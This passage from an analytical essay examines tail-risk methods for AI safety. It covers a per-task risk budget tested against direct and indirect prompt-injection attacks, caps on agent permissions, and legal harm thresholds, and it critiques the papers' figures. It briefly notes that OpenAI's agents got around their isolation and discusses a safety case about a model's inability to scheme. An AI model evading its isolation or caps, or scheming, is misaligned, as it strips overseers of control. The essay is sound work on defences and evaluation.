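Training on the worst 90% is close to training on the average. On harmlessness, the model trained on the worst 10% did better than the one trained on the worst 90%, even across the worst 80%, so focusing on the tail did not visibly hurt its broader performance. On film reviews, it seems to have done worse in ordinary cases by 0.10, but scores varied by about 0.25 between training runs, so the difference could be chance.

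These results concern common bad answers rather than rare disasters. The smallest tail was the worst 10% of answers, and an answer that occurs once in 10,000 makes up only a thousandth of it. The method also averages over prompts, so it gives extra weight to the worst answers to each prompt but not to the worst prompts. A model could therefore score very well on this measure and still respond terribly to one request in 10,000.

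The main experiments used a model with 70 million parameters, tiny by current standards, although Liu and colleagues also tried models of 2.8 billion and 8 billion. They checked some results with a second automated judge, but they didn't use it to compare the adjustable model with the one trained on the worst 90%, so the largest gap in the table depends only on the first judge's scores.

The adjustable model took about 8% longer to train than one with a fixed tail. The burden of choosing the tail is harder to measure, and Liu and colleagues offer no general rule for the choice. They also warn that someone could misuse the setting to make the model less cautious, and recommend restricting it in medicine, law and emergency response.

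### A risk budget for agents

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to agents while they work. Each task starts with a risk budget of 20 points. Before each step, the system samples 200 possible outputs, scores the risk of each and averages roughly the worst 5% of the scores. If that average exceeds the remaining budget, the system rejects the step and tries another. After about three failed attempts, it stops the task. Each step that goes ahead uses some of the budget, so early risks leave less room for later ones.

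Fixed rules supply part of each action's score. Reading a harmless file scores 0.4 points. An irreversible action of the most dangerous kind, aimed at someone outside the organisation, scores 47.5 before any adjustment by a language model, well over the 20-point budget that all actions share. The scoring therefore discourages irreversible actions, but 50 harmless reads would also use up the budget, so it can stop a long, safe task simply because it is long.

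The researchers tested the system on a benchmark in which attackers put malicious instructions either in the user's request or in material that the agent's tools return. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, averaged over four language models.

| | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 76.9% | 48.6% |
| Budget applied to average risk | 78.9% | 46.8% |
| Budget applied to tail risk | 45.2% | 29.7% |

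The tail-based budget clearly reduced successful attacks, but by less than Pan and colleagues claim in the text of their paper. They report average safety improvements of 48% for direct attacks and 70% for indirect ones, but the averages in their table give reductions of 41% and 39%.

The middle row may overstate the case against using the mean. A step's mean risk is never higher than the average of its worst 5%, so the same budget of 20 allows more when applied to the mean. Unless the researchers lowered the budget to compensate, the result may only show that a looser limit stops fewer attacks.

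The full system gives extra weight to the worst of the sampled outputs, and removing this weighting raised the success rate of direct attacks to 62.5%. But under the published settings, the heaviest weight is only about 5% larger than the lightest, which seems too small a difference to explain the increase.

The defence needed 2.34 times as much computation as an undefended agent. Its effect on ordinary work seems small. On AgentDojo, GPT-4o completed 63.32% of tasks with the defence and 56.74% without it. The paper reports a false positive rate of 36.68%, but this equals the share of tasks not completed, so it includes tasks the agent would have failed anyway as well as any legitimate activity the defence blocked.

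All these figures count successful attacks without measuring how much harm they did. The budget also applies to each task separately, so if a flaw in the risk scorer let through the same harmful action in a million tasks, every one of those tasks could stay within its budget.

### Capping severity

A cap on severity removes the far tail of the distribution, so the evaluator no longer has to estimate it. The table shows the mean harm of a failure when severity follows a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 unit and a control limits any harm that would exceed the cap to the cap itself.

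| Tail index | Cap of 100 units | Cap of 10,000 | Cap of 1 million | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3 |
| 1.2 | 4.0 | 5.2 | 5.7 | 6 |
| 1.0 | 5.6 | 10.2 | 14.8 | infinite |
| 0.8 | 8.6 | 27.5 | 75.2 | infinite |

If harm is capped at 100 units, an evaluator who can't tell whether the tail index is 1.5 or 0.8 is uncertain about the mean by a factor of three. With a cap of 1 million, the factor is 25. She would need to observe a very large number of failures to estimate the index well enough to narrow the range as much as lowering the cap from 1 million to 100 does.

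The most direct way to cap harm is to limit an agent's permissions. An agent without permission to send money abroad can't lose money that way, even if its reasoning fails. When copies of an agent share a flaw, the cap has to apply to all of them together, as with the daily refund limit discussed earlier.

Making actions reversible works differently, and it doesn't always make the tail lighter. Suppose a company delays every deletion for a week, and staff catch 90% of the wrong ones before they take effect. If staff are equally likely to catch small and large mistakes, this cuts the mean by a factor of ten but leaves the tail index unchanged. The worst deletions become rarer but no less severe. The delay makes the tail lighter only if staff are better at catching large mistakes. The rollback in Pan and colleagues' system is weaker still, because it returns the agent to its state before a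 rejected step and doesn't undo completed steps.

Caps make agents less useful. An agent with a $500 refund limit has to pass larger refunds to a person, so the company pays more in wages and customers wait. A company that holds transfers overnight can't make urgent payments. These drawbacks occur every day, while the benefit may come once in years, so managers will be tempted to raise the limits. A cap on money also doesn't prevent leaked medical records or discrimination. Finally, a cap works only if the agent can't get around it, and OpenAI's agents got around their isolation.

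Even so, a cap is the best of these options for decisions with large and irreversible stakes. An evaluator can test a cap by checking whether the AI has a given permission and trying to get around the restriction, but she has no comparable way to check the probability of a disaster that has never happened.

### Legal and company thresholds

Lawmakers and AI companies mostly name a level of harm and focus on the risk of exceeding it, rather than using the mean or CVaR. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish how they assess "catastrophic risk". In 2025, DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model couldn't cause "severe harm" by scheming, but it didn't define the term. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) therefore had to choose a definition before assessing the argument.

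| Definition | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage |
| UK National Protective Security Authority, "severe" | 101 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties | Billions of pounds |
| Barrett and colleagues, "severe harm" | 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties | More than $1 billion |
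| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025), "severe harm" | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| DeepMind, "severe harm" | No figure | No figure |

The first three definitions apply to a single incident. According to Barrett and colleagues, New York's RAISE Act uses the same figures as SB 53. OpenAI's financial threshold was at least a hundred times higher than California's, so an AI failure that cost $50 billion could be catastrophic under California law but not severe by OpenAI's standard.

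In a separate paper, DeepMind described severe harms as incidents that "significantly harm humanity" and left society to set the exact threshold. It excluded harms that happen regularly, such as car crashes. Barrett and colleagues reply that until society agrees on a threshold, the developer has to state which harms its argument covers. They are right, because nobody can test a claim about severe harm without knowing which harms would disprove it.

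The reviewers' own examples show how much the choice of threshold matters. To show that people can cause severe harm without exceptional stealth, they cite the CrowdStrike outage and a 2012 software error at the trading firm Knight Capital. The outage cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. Knight Capital's error sent over 4 million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million, less than half the reviewers' threshold.

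SB 53 also counts harm as a catastrophe only if the AI model gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. If an AI model wrote a faulty update that caused another outage like CrowdStrike's, the outage would probably not qualify, however much it cost.

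A threshold is simple, and investigators can usually tell afterwards whether an incident crossed it. But like VaR, it does not distinguish between 51 deaths and 51 million. It also ignores all harm below the threshold. The millions of sexualised images that Grok posted would probably not meet any of the numerical definitions in the table, and neither would the attack on Hugging Face, given the known damage. The EU's AI Act sets a much lower bar for a "serious incident", which can be a single death or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. This covers more moral failures, but it also means many more reports for companies to write and regulators to read.

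How much harm a threshold leaves out depends on the tail index. Suppose financial losses from AI failures follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of $10,000. With an index of 1.2, one failure in a million costs more than $1 billion, and these failures account for 10% of the expected loss. A regulator who looked only at them would ignore the other 90%. With an index of 0.8 and losses capped at $1 trillion, failures costing more than $1 billion account for about 82% of the expected loss.
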